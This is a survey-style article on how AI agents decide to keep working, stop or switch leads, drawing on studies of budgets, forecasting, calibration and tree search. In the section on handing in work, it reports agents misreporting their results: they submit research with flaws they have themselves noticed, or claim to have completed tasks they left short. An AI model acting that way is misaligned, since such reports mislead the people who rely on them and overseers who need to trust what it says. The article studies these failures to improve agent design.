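The studies agree on that narrower point, since o4-mini also withdrew money from failing divisions when it decided alone and could see their results. The escalation appeared when Barkett and colleagues added a second agent or a personal stake. Neither study gave an agent a long record of its own fruitless work.

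Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether agents are less likely to switch to a productive line of search after following a dead end. They built small collections of invented documents for agents to search, and inserted ten earlier search steps into the agent's history. These steps either led down a dead end or were neutral but equally long. Compared with the neutral steps, the dead end lowered the rate of switching by between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points in seven of the nine models tested, by 63.5 points in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, and not at all in MiniMax M2.5. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

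Xiao and Yu also described identical work either as the agent's own or as someone else's, and detected no difference in switching. Feeling responsible for the first decision is one of the main explanations of escalation in people, but the agents appear to have continued a pattern in the text regardless of who had produced it.

Failed steps can also make an agent's later work worse in general. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) tested this in a simulated household by resuming runs from the same point, with the same number of actions left, after inserting either failed actions with their error messages or neutral text of the same length. The failed actions lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the neutral text did. Deleting the record of old failures might therefore help an agent, but without that record it might try the same things again.

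### Recognising failure too late

A well-informed agent would notice when a task was becoming hopeless. In the BAGEN study, Lin and colleagues tested whether agents do. They let the agents work without a budget limit, then used the recorded runs to collect the turn-by-turn forecasts described earlier, so the tokens spent on forecasting didn't add to the run's token count. Each forecast gave either a range for the budget still needed or a verdict that the task was impossible.

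The study covered five models and four kinds of task: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require several searches, software repairs from SWE-bench, and the simulated warehouse. Each model completed 128 runs of each task, or 64 for software repairs. Each combination of model and task produced 2,000 to 3,000 forecasts.

In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of these judgments look wrong only in hindsight, since a model that solves 70% of its tasks is right to call each one feasible at the start, including those it will fail. But hindsight doesn't explain why, in all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it.

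The weaker models tended to be more optimistic. Qwen3 235B solved only 7% of the Sokoban puzzles, and its first forecasts scored 6.3% on a measure that weighs feasible and impossible cases equally, about what it would have got by calling every puzzle solvable. Skill at a task correlated only weakly with skill at forecasting (about 0.35). Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranges contained the true cost more often. Three of the five models never correctly identified a failing search run.

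The forecasts were still good enough to be useful. Stopping each run at the first forecast of "impossible" gave the savings reported earlier, for a loss of 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points in the success rate. The models differed in how they traded one against the other:

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved in failed runs | False alarms, as a share of forecasts in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
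| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

Gemini saved more than Sonnet or Qwen and raised fewer false alarms, so an agent can save more without raising more false alarms. Most of the savings came from the warehouse and software repair runs. The search runs were so short that they usually ended before any alarm.

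Training improved some of these forecasts much more than others. After Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples from Sokoban, its accuracy at telling feasible puzzles from impossible ones rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But the cost ranges it predicted contained the true figure only 47% of the time, even after a second stage of training. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another. An operator who wants reliable forecasts may therefore need to train or test the agent on each kind of work separately.

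### Working on after the answer

Agents also keep working after a lead has produced the right answer. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of software-repair runs and later ran the benchmark's official tests, which the agents never saw, on each version. In most of the settings they studied, agents that solved a task took between 35% and 60% of their steps after their code was correct.

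Qwen3-Coder typically reached its first correct repair at step 30 and stopped at step 48. Laguna-XS.2, another open model, continued for a median of 57 steps after its first correct repair. The newer commercial models worked faster but also kept going after a correct repair. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had one by step 9 and continued for another 10 steps, while GPT-6 Luna continued for 6. Agents spent about half to two-thirds of the extra steps on verification and most of the rest on exploring the code. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct repair, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one.

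The agent can't know at the time that its repair is correct, so only part of this work is over-commitment. On the main benchmark, Qwen3-Coder's first edit was correct in 82% of the runs that reached a correct repair, but in only about 36% of all runs, because most runs never reached one. An agent with roughly a one-in-three chance of being right has good reason to check. Even an agent that knew exactly when to stop could save no more than the lag measured by Cim and colleagues, and a real stopping rule would save less.

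People seem to distribute their effort differently from AI models. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people with six open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The puzzles that took people longer also took the models longer, so both responded to difficulty. But in a set of 400 visual puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas the models wrote more when they failed. A set of intuitive reasoning problems showed the same pattern, though the difference for people was small enough to be chance.

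On the third task, which tested reasoning about relations, the result depended on how Wang analysed the data. People and models both took longer on the puzzles they solved when he analysed them separately, but the models again took longer on the ones they got wrong when he compared the two groups directly on shared puzzles. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so neither result is secure.

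One interpretation is that people give up quickly when they see no way forward and persist when they are making progress. But some people worked for a long time without success. In their failed attempts at the visual puzzles, the median number of changes to the grid was 16 in the fastest quarter and 79 in the slowest. The models' failed reasoning contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", in the visual puzzles, and more repetition in the relational ones. A program that monitors an agent could perhaps use these as signs that the agent is stuck.

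Long failed attempts do not by themselves show that a model should have stopped sooner. In Fudenberg and colleagues' analysis, even an ideal decision-maker is wrong more often after deliberating for a long time. The data also include only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so we can compare different models on the same puzzle but can't see what one model would do over repeated attempts.

### Checking a belief from outside

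An overconfident agent undervalues checking, so telling it to check whenever checking seems worthwhile will not help much. A remedy has to rely on something other than the agent's confidence.

An agent could store every fact with its source, such as a tool's output, a person, another agent or its own inference. In the AI Village, the entry for the contact list would then have shown that o3 mentioned it in the chat and that nobody had opened it. An agent could also have seen that all four memories had the same source and counted them as one piece of evidence.

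Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that recorded sources, independent judges and fresh checks of the environment were among the controls that could have addressed most of the failures they studied. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because the agent would often have followed the same faulty plan again. The researchers based these judgements on past runs and did not test the controls.

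*Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's beliefs before the agent stores them. After each observation, the agent drafts an update to its beliefs, a separate checker compares the draft with the evidence, and the agent revises the draft. The agent still decides how to respond to the checker, so the system depends on the agent revising its beliefs when the checker finds a problem.

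A checker is most useful when its evidence is independent of the agent's. A second agent that reads the same memories will probably repeat the same mistake, whereas test results and error messages don't depend on what the agent believes. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their own first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. In the same study, agents doing terminal work usually noticed their mistakes, but with less informative feedback they solved only 19% of the tasks.

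Where no such test exists, another model can review the run, but general-purpose models are not yet good at this. Rahman and colleagues tried six leading models, and the best found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the software and terminal runs. A much smaller model that they trained on human-marked examples did better. Using it to choose among several attempts at each terminal task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%.

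Finding contrary evidence helps only if it changes the agent's answer. In another of their experiments, Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer at the start. GPT-5.6 Sol became 41 percentage points less likely to retrieve any document that contradicted the suggestion, and its accuracy fell by 42 points. GLM-5 retrieved such documents as often as before, but its accuracy still fell by 21 points. The suggestion hardly affected Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5. Instructions to look for opposing evidence led some agents to open more of it but answer less accurately.

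Designers can start with quick, conclusive checks, because these remain worthwhile even when an agent is confident. In the earlier example, an agent that is 90% sure of its lead assigns a value of 0 to a single 90% accurate test and a value of 2 to certainty. A designer can also require the agent to confirm that any file, person or account it relies on exists before it does anything else. The check has to examine the thing itself. Searching for the contact list by name would have turned up Sonnet's file, but opening the file would have shown that it was empty.

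For leads that no quick check can settle, an operator can set the budget from a base rate, the share of similar past leads that proved true. Suppose an agent gives a certain kind of lead a 90% chance of being true, but only 10% of such leads have proved true. At 10%, the 90% accurate test is worth 5.4 again, and the silent search is not worth starting. Evidence from outside the agent can then justify a larger budget. Another approach is to recalibrate the model so that about 90% of the leads it rates at 90% are true.

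A base rate requires a record of similar cases, which a new kind of task lacks, and it gives a strong lead the same starting budget as a weak one. But the errors it causes may be smaller than the ones it prevents. Suppose an operator limits the silent search to 4.4 hours, as if the lead had a 50% chance of being live, when the agent's estimate of 90% would have allowed 8.8 hours. The shorter limit loses 5.8 on average if the agent was right, and saves 18.9 if the right figure was 10%. The shorter limit is better if the agent's 90% should have been 10% in more than about a quarter of cases.

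## What is lost when an agent gives up too early?

Giving up on a good lead too early can lose more than pursuing a false one for too long, but it is easy to overlook. If an agent spends six hours on a false lead, its operator can see the expense on the bill. If it drops a good lead after ten minutes, the operator sees only a short, inexpensive run, with no record of what the agent would have gained by continuing.

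### Comparing the two errors

The silent search described earlier had even odds, a payoff of 100 and work at 5 an hour. The agent should quit that search after 4.4 hours without success.

Suppose an agent has searched for one hour and found nothing. The probability that the lead is live has fallen to 38%, but searching on to the 4.4-hour mark would still bring an average net gain of 17, which the agent forfeits if it quits now. If it is still searching at 4.4 hours and continues to 8.8, it loses 12 on average.

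Some searches succeed before these points, so the losses are smaller when averaged over all leads. An agent that always quits after an hour loses 13.8 per lead, and one that always stays until 8.8 hours loses 6.5. An agent would have to stay for about 12 hours to lose as much as by quitting after one.

The balance depends on the numbers:

| Lead | Best quitting time | Loss from never starting | Loss from quitting at half the best time | Loss from staying twice the best time |
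|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% likely, pays 100 | 4.4 hours | 29.0 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 50% likely, pays 1,000 | 9.2 hours | 467 | 33 | 18 |
| 20% likely, pays 100 | 1.6 hours | 3.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

When a lead could yield a lot, giving up too early is a worse mistake than pursuing it too long. The reverse is true when the lead is weak. An agent that gives up can lose at most the value of the lead, but the loss from continuing too long grows with every hour. A budget cap limits that growing loss but doesn't reduce the loss from giving up too early.

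### An abandoned lead gives no feedback

An agent that gives up on a lead gets no further evidence about it, so if it underestimated the lead's chance of success, it won't correct that estimate. Persisting too long tends to be a self-correcting mistake, because each hour without results lowers the agent's estimate until it quits.

The economist Michael Rothschild analysed this problem in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974). A shop can charge either of two prices but doesn't know how many customers will buy at each, and it learns about a price only while charging it. Rothschild showed that even a shop that experiments in the best possible way may settle permanently on the less profitable price, which economists call incomplete learning. A run of bad luck with the better price can make another trial seem not worth the expected loss, and the shop then never discovers its mistake.

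An agent can fall into the same trap more easily if it counts every lead it abandons as false. Suppose half of all leads of a certain kind are live, with the payoffs above, but the agent initially believes that only 12% are. It searches each one for 25 minutes and succeeds on 9% of them. Because it treats the rest as false, it lowers its estimate to 9%. Searching is worthwhile only when the estimate is above 10%, so the agent never investigates such a lead again. If it had started at 20%, it would have searched each lead for 1.6 hours, succeeded on 28% and raised its estimate.

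An agent that abandons a lead should record it as unresolved rather than false, because twenty-five minutes without a result reduce the odds that the lead is live by less than a fifth. Base rates can correct an overconfident agent, but they will be too low if past agents gave up early and their abandoned leads were counted as false.

An operator can measure how often agents drop live leads by continuing a random sample of abandoned ones. In the example, agents that quit after an hour will abandon about 80 of every 100 leads, and 30 of those 80 will be live. Reopening eight of the 80 at random would yield about three live leads.

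### Dropping, pausing and restarting

An agent that stops work on a lead can discard what it learned, or it can pause the lead and keep notes on what it checked, what it found and how likely the lead still seems. After a pause, it can return if the prize grows, new evidence arrives or its other leads fail. The index rule for several leads assumes this kind of pause, since a lead that the agent sets aside keeps its place in the ranking.

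The notes can save a lot of repeated work. In the folder of ten files, an agent that pauses after finding eight empty and returns without notes may have to reopen those eight, at a total cost of 48, before it reaches one it hasn't seen.

An agent can also restart, keeping the lead but discarding the current attempt. This helps when an attempt's length depends heavily on luck. Suppose half of all attempts at a repair take one hour and the other half take 100 hours, perhaps because the agent sometimes begins with an unsuitable approach. The repair is worth 100 and each hour costs 5. An agent that always persists needs 50.5 hours on average and loses 152.5. An agent that gives up after an hour earns 45 on average. An agent that restarts after every unsuccessful hour needs two hours on average and earns 90.

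Solution times like these are called heavy-tailed, meaning that very long times are common enough to dominate the average. *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman, 1993) proves that if the distribution of times is known and attempts are independent, restarting at a well-chosen fixed interval gives the lowest expected time. For unknown distributions, it gives a schedule of attempts with lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, whose expected time is within a logarithmic factor of the best.

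Restarting would not help in the silent search, because an old attempt at a live lead is as likely to succeed in the next minute as a new one, and no attempt at a dead lead can succeed. A restart also throws away any partial progress, which matters in most of the work people give to agents.

### Agents stop after handing in work

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, examined when agents stop on their own. One of their two benchmarks, AutoLab, has 36 research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Seven models attempted each task three times, and 665 of the runs had complete records. The agent ended 65.6% of those runs itself, after using a median of 32% of the budget. On the other benchmark, FrontierSWE, nine models worked on 34 software tasks with a 20-hour cap, and 77.4% of runs ended early, at a median of 53% of the cap.

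To estimate what the agents gave up, the researchers compared each stopped run with other runs by the same model on the same task that were still working and were within 5 points of it when it stopped. By the deadline, these other runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. These figures could overstate what a stopped agent would have gained, because the agents that kept going may have had more ideas left. On AutoLab, however, the gain remained when the researchers also matched the runs on how recently they had improved.

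Agents tended to stop just after submitting work for a grade. This is partly unavoidable, since an agent that has decided to stop will submit its work first. The agent's current score did not predict whether it would stop. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs. In their final messages, 87% of the AutoLab agents that stopped claimed to have completed the task, and 3% mentioned the time.

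A better rule would weigh the chance of another improvement against its likely size. Zheng and colleagues found that a long spell without progress made an improvement less likely in the next step, clearly on FrontierSWE but only slightly on AutoLab, and had no detectable effect on the size of the improvement. The size depended on headroom, the distance between a run's best score and the level that other runs reach on the task. For example, two runs of the same model had both gone about 10% of the budget without progress. The run with a score of 65 later gained another 22.7 points, and the one with 91 gained 1.0.

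The researchers also used the recorded grades to calculate how different restart rules would have scored. Starting a fresh run whenever an agent quit, and keeping the best result, added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE by using time the agents had left. Adding a second rule, which also restarted runs still in progress after 20% of the budget had passed without improvement, lowered the score by 4.6 points on AutoLab and 11.5 on FrontierSWE.

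This is consistent with the theory of heavy tails, which concerns the time to a first success. These agents were improving a score step by step, and a restart discarded their progress. The calculation assumes that a fresh agent would behave the same with less time left, which seems reasonable because agents checked a clock in only a tenth of the AutoLab runs.

The models made different errors. Restarting after a quit helped GPT-5.5 most, adding 13.4 points on AutoLab. A rule that ended runs when the likely further gain was too small for the time required hardly helped GPT-5.5, but it added 14.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which tended to keep working after its progress had slowed.

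### Finding a flaw and reporting the result anyway

On research tasks, agents also hand in work despite recognizing what it still needs. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave eight combinations of model and harness 100 tasks based on published science, and had an AI judge look for 45 kinds of failure in the 800 runs. The judge found that agents stopped too early in 16.1% of runs and persisted on a dead end in 20.2%. In 82.5%, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and submitted it without fixing the flaw.

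In one such run, an agent compared a simple method of forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network, and reported that the simple method's error was 22.4% lower. In its own review, the agent noted that the network had almost certainly failed to train, which made the finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a one-line comparison with a basic forecast, but it did neither and left the 22.4% figure in the abstract. Either check would have taken little work and could have overturned the main conclusion, so its value of information was high.

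Another agent gave up on its best lead and kept working on a poor one. It had to estimate hidden quantities in six physical systems, and its result was the average of six scores. One score was −12.1, which the agent correctly identified as the main problem. After one more unsuccessful attempt to improve it, the agent spent its remaining effort on a system where it was already doing well and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised the average by 0.07, the same gain it would have got by raising the worst score from −12.1 to −11.7.

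In Fei and colleagues' study, the two models that most often gave up too early also persisted most often on dead ends. GPT-5 mini had 44 premature terminations in 100 runs and 27 cases of persistence on a dead end, Qwen3.7-Max had 23 and 28, and Claude Opus 4.8 had only 7 and 11. If the models differed only in patience, those that gave up most often should have been the least likely to persist on dead ends. Better judgement of what further work is worth can apparently reduce both errors.

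These counts are approximate. The judge agreed well with human experts overall, but the researchers are less confident in the categories that depend on seeing the agent's reasoning, including these two. Every run also had a fixed budget of time and tokens, and the researchers could not rule out that some agents stopped because they were running out of either.

### Long tasks and tight limits

Agents are more likely to stop with most of the work undone when a task is large. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks. The reference solutions exchanged between about 64,000 and 1 million tokens with their tools, and the researchers scaled the limit on tool calls to match. On average, agents completed 90.4% of the goals on the smallest tasks and 46.8% on the largest.

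Some agents submitted a final answer that failed after completing less than a quarter of the goals, with more than half of their tool calls left. They accounted for 2.4% of failed submissions on the smallest tasks and 54.0% on the largest. The allowance was at most about one and a half times the number of calls in the reference solution, so these agents had made fewer than about three-quarters as many calls as the reference.

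Memory limits may explain part of this. The harness replaced an agent's earlier text with a summary whenever the text reached about 200,000 tokens, so an agent could have lost track of unfinished goals on the largest tasks. Persistence also raised goal completion less on those tasks. Liu and colleagues examined runs that had met a failure before using as many calls as the reference. The extra allowance raised the share of goals these runs completed from 61.0% to 88.6% on the smallest tasks, but only from 51.2% to 56.9% on the largest. It still raised the share of the largest tasks that they finished completely from 5.3% to 27.4%.

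In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), unresolved runs ended more often because time ran out than because the agent stopped. The benchmark gave 17 models 46 difficult tasks, usually with a 90-minute limit. Of 660 unresolved runs, 79% were still working when time ran out, and only 19% ended because the agent stopped. The timed-out runs were far from finished, and each model's average score on them was between 0.10 and 0.35 out of 1.

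Runs were capped at 90 minutes, so the results don't show how often these agents would have quit later. Li and colleagues also made the tasks harder until one strong model struggled to finish them in that time. Even so, 14 agents stopped with a score of at least 0.75 but short of a pass. On one task, seven different models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. Most of the marks came from hidden tests, so these agents could not see that anything was missing.

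### Which early stops are mistakes?

These results suggest that agents tend to stop once they have something to hand in, whether or not further work would be worthwhile. AutoLab and FrontierSWE provide the most direct evidence, and the research reports with known flaws and the nearly finished terminal tasks fit the same pattern. The late warnings in the BAGEN study, where agents called failing tasks feasible until near the end, are also compatible with it. An agent that estimates the value of further work poorly can stop too early on one task and too late on another.

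But some of these stops may have been sensible outside the test. AutoLab's scoring doesn't penalise time, so an agent there should continue as long as it might improve its score. An owner who pays by the hour might not want to spend the rest of the budget to gain 4.8 points. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped after 21% of the budget. They ranked last among the seven models in progress per hour allowed but gained the most per hour worked. Measuring progress per hour worked favours agents that stop early, because early work is usually the most productive, but the two still ranked first and third when Zheng and colleagues compared all seven over the same early period.

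Other agents stopped without deciding to give up. In about 11% of the AutoLab cases, the agent announced a next step and ended its turn, wrote a tool request as ordinary text, which the harness did not run, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. One of the research agents stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written only a hypothesis and said it was ready for the next instruction. In a chat, a person would have replied and the work would have continued. A harness could recover these runs by telling the agent to continue, without changing how the agent judges a lead.

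### Training an agent to persist

An agent's persistence depends partly on its training data. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained four versions of a small Qwen model to imitate a stronger model, using about 59,000 records of the stronger model completing tasks on a command line. Each version learned from only the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each record. The later parts of the records often show the stronger model recovering from an error, so the shorter extracts contained fewer examples of recovery.

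| Training length (tokens) | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 |

The agent with the shortest training often gave up after an error. On a task with a faulty web-scraping program, it never recovered after seeing the fault. It dismissed the problem, edited the report instead of the corrupted data, or turned to an unrelated error. Longer training helped most when the first attempt was bound to fail. In one task, the agent had to repair a software build that was broken at the start. It succeeded in two of eight attempts with the shortest training and seven of eight with the longest.

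The evidence that the longest training caused too much persistence is weaker. In failed attempts at the web-scraping task, that agent often had a working program, noticed a small formatting problem, and then kept correcting it or broke the program. Its successful runs also took an average of 12.7 rounds, versus 10.8 after training on 12,000 tokens, but some of the extra rounds may come from solving more tasks that need a long recovery. With only eight attempts per task, results can also vary a lot by chance, and Dang and colleagues disregard differences of one or two successes.

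They then trained agents in two stages, first on the opening 8,000 tokens of every record and then on longer extracts from records whose later parts the model could already predict fairly well. The best selection gave 126 successful attempts, compared with 110 for the agent trained on 16,000 tokens from the start. Using all the eligible long records in the second stage gave 123, so most of the improvement did not depend on the selection. The two-stage agents also received additional rounds of training, which may account for part of the gain.

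## Do agents that weigh cost against information perform better?

Since late 2025, several research groups have built agents that take cost into account when choosing their next step. The simplest design shows the agent how much of its budget is left. Other designs give the agent the odds that a lead is true, score each possible step, or use an ordinary program to determine when to stop. Nearly all of these agents did better than similar agents without the addition. Some of the gains came from better choices about what to check, but others probably came from finishing before the budget ran out.

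### Showing the agent its remaining budget

A language model has no information about its budget unless the text it reads includes it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave this information to agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Their Budget Tracker adds a line after every tool result with the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. The agent's instructions also recommend how to search at each budget level. With more than 70% of the budget left, the agent should send three to five varied searches at once and open up to three pages. Between 10% and 30%, it should send one narrow search and open at most one page. Below 10%, it should make another call only if essential.

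The main test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. With limits of 100 searches and 100 page visits, the tracker raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 12.6% to 14.6%. Across three models and three sets of questions, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. With only 10 calls per tool, the agent with the tracker answered 12.8% correctly, about the same as the ordinary agent with 100. Each question cost 6.8 cents instead of 9.9.

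The tenfold difference in budget exaggerates the saving, because the ordinary agent used only about 14 of its 100 searches on average. When both agents had 10 calls per tool, the one with the tracker cost 6.8 cents per question instead of 5.2, but it answered 12.8% of the questions correctly instead of 10.3%. Each additional correct answer therefore cost about 64 cents. Raising the ordinary agent's limit from 10 to 100 also produced more correct answers, but each additional one cost about $2.

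The tracker made a much larger difference in software repair. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with a cap on the number of tool calls:

| Cap on tool calls | Solved without the tracker | Solved with the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| 60 | 53.2% | not tested |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

At a cap of 50, the ordinary agent used 46 calls on average, and ten more calls raised its success rate by 16 points. Many of its runs probably hit the cap in the middle of a repair. An agent that can see that it is near the cap can finish and submit its work in time, so much of this gain may have little to do with choosing better checks.

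On the web questions, the ordinary agent rarely came near its limit, using up a budget of 50 searches on fewer than 1% of the BrowseComp questions. The tracker seems to help on these questions by making the agent less likely to stop too early. Liu and colleagues observed that the ordinary agent often stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck, with no information about how much budget it had left.

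### Continuing or changing direction

The same study describes a fuller system called BATS, which adds a plan and a check to the tracker. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into broad ones, which can produce candidate answers, and narrow ones, which can confirm or rule out a candidate. It keeps a checklist of everything it has tried, including failures, so it doesn't repeat them.

When the agent proposes an answer, the model checks it against each condition in the question and marks the condition as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable. It then makes one of three decisions:

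- It accepts the answer if every condition is satisfied.
- It continues if only a few conditions are unverifiable, the approach still looks sound and enough budget remains.
- It pivots, which means dropping the current plan for another, if the plan has a basic flaw, if searches have failed repeatedly, or if too little budget remains to fix this attempt.

If the agent continues or pivots, the model also writes a summary of what it found and why the attempt failed. The model assesses in words whether an approach looks promising, and never calculates the value of the current lead or its alternatives.

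With Gemini 2.5 Pro, BATS correctly answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions, nearly twice as many as the ordinary agent. For each question, it made about 87 searches and 14 page visits and cost about $1.10, eleven times as much as the ordinary agent. Even after accepting an answer, BATS starts new attempts until one of its budgets runs out, and then picks the best answer.

In a fairer comparison, the ordinary agent spent the same budget on repeated attempts and took the most common answer. BATS still did better on a sample of 200 questions. On a set of Chinese questions, a version of BATS that stopped at its first accepted answer reached 37% accuracy for about 23 cents a question, while repeated attempts cost more than 50 cents for a similar result. The same version scored 18.7% on BrowseComp, 17.0% without planning and 15.4% without the check.

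### Giving the agent the odds

An agent that is told its remaining budget may still misjudge how likely a lead is to be true. *Calibrate-Then-Act* estimates the relevant probabilities in a separate step and writes them into the agent's instructions. The agent must still decide whether another check is worthwhile. The researchers tested this on three tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In each task a correct answer is worth 1, and every check multiplies the reward by a discount factor below 1.

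One task is a variant of Weitzman's boxes in which exactly one box holds a prize and the agent can choose a box without opening it. On 100 puzzles with three boxes, the best policy earned an average of 0.649. The model earned 0.625 when it had the odds and 0.476 when it didn't. The odds helped only when the model reasoned in writing. With the odds but no written reasoning, it earned 0.436.

The paper gives a simple rule for this puzzle. The agent should choose the likeliest box if its probability is above the discount factor γ, and otherwise check that box. This is correct for two boxes, because a single check always reveals where the prize is, so checking is worth exactly γ. With three or more boxes, the rule can be wrong. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and γ is 0.55. Choosing the first box immediately is worth 0.5. If the agent checks it and finds it empty, two equally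 likely boxes remain, and a second check is then worth 0.55. Checking first is therefore worth

0.55 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55) ≈ 0.43.

An agent following the simple rule would check, because 0.5 is below 0.55, and would lose about 0.07.

The proof in the paper's appendix supports a different rule. If *q* is the probability of the likeliest box, the agent should compare *q* with the value of checking that box,

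γ × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × value of the remaining boxes),

and calculate the last term in the same way. This value is never above γ, because the remaining boxes are worth at most 1. An agent is therefore right to choose a box whose probability is above γ, but a probability below γ doesn't by itself justify a check. The simple rule errs only towards checking too much. The researchers compared the model with the full calculation, so the mistake doesn't affect the 94% match reported earlier.

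### What better calibration was worth

In the question-answering task, the agent can answer from memory or retrieve a document first. Retrieving multiplies its reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65, so the agent should retrieve if its chance of being right with a document, multiplied by this factor, is higher than its chance of being right from memory.

The model was very bad at judging whether it could answer a question from memory. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that were correct, was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of that gap must come from overconfidence, because the model could answer only 23% of the questions from memory. The researchers used a separate set of questions to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into the actual success rate, which reduced the error to 0.029.

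The reward rose much less, from 0.283 to 0.293. Calibration alone doesn't let an agent separate easy questions from hard ones. A model that reported 23% confidence in every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated but would have no basis for choosing between questions. An agent that used only the average success rates, 23% from memory and 58% with a document, would retrieve whenever the discount factor was above 0.39 and earn about 0.26. The model earned more than this even without the corrected confidence, so it could already distinguish, to some extent, the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

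The file-reading task is closer to an agent's ordinary work. The agent has to write code that answers a question about a data file whose format it doesn't know. It can test one detail of the format at a time, such as which character separates the columns, or run its code and see whether it works. The file's name contains hints, which a small separate program learned to turn into probabilities.

The researchers then trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the rewards. Without the probabilities, the trained agent always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, whatever the test cost. When given the probabilities, it adapted to the costs, and its average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268 (3.5%). The difference was statistically clear only when running the code cost no more than a test.

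Much of this gain may come from knowing the odds, and little from weighing them against the costs. A fixed policy that used the odds to guess the format and ran the code first did about as well as the trained agent in most conditions. The trained agent was clearly better only when running the code cost four times as much as a test.

Wrong odds lowered the reward, which fell to 0.251 when the researchers swapped the probabilities of right and wrong options in 40% of the predictions. This was no better than giving every option equal odds, and worse than training without any odds. The reward fell to 0.203 when the predictions gave wrong options a probability of 95%. A designer who supplies odds from past cases should therefore check that those cases still resemble the agent's current work.

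### Scoring steps and branches

An agent can also keep several lines of reasoning open and decide which to extend. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, arrange these lines as branches of a tree. A language model proposes each new step and then scores how much progress it made. Li and colleagues ask for the change since the previous step, because models tend to be overconfident when they rate their work as a whole. The program chooses which branch to extend at random, with a probability proportional to

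(score of the branch)^(1/*r*),

where *r* is the fraction of the budget that remains. Suppose two branches have scores of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget, the program extends the better one 67% of the time. This rises to 80% with half the budget left and 94% with a quarter left.

The shift makes sense because an agent gains less from exploring when it has little budget left to act on what it finds. But the designer chose the formula rather than deriving it from the value of information. It also gives the agent no reason to stop early, and the search normally continues until the budget is gone.

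Li and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions that require facts from several documents. With 5 tool calls, a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time on average. With 20 calls spent on independent attempts and a majority vote, it scored 33.4%. They then added the parts of the method one at a time, with a limit of 10 calls:

| Method | Average share of exact answers |
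|---|---|
| Independent attempts with a majority vote | 26.8% |
| Tree with branches chosen at random | 21.5% |
| Tree with scored branches | 30.9% |
| Tree with scored branches and the budget formula | 38.8% |

Keeping more branches open made the agent perform worse until it had a way to choose among them. The budget formula then improved performance almost as much as the scores did.

The paper also proves that the search will very probably reach an answer if the budget is large enough. The proof assumes there is a path on which every step earns a higher score, and it doesn't show that the answer will be correct.

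Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, build on this tree search. Their controller chooses whether the agent should search for evidence, split the question into parts or answer it. Each option gets the score

max(0, progress + structure − budget penalty) / (budget cost + a small constant).

The progress term is based on the language model's estimate of how the step would help. The structure term reflects signs such as a missing link between two facts or a search that has begun to repeat itself. The penalty lowers the scores for searching and splitting as the budget runs down. Fixed rules then adjust the scores, for example to prevent a premature answer, and the agent takes the option with the highest score.

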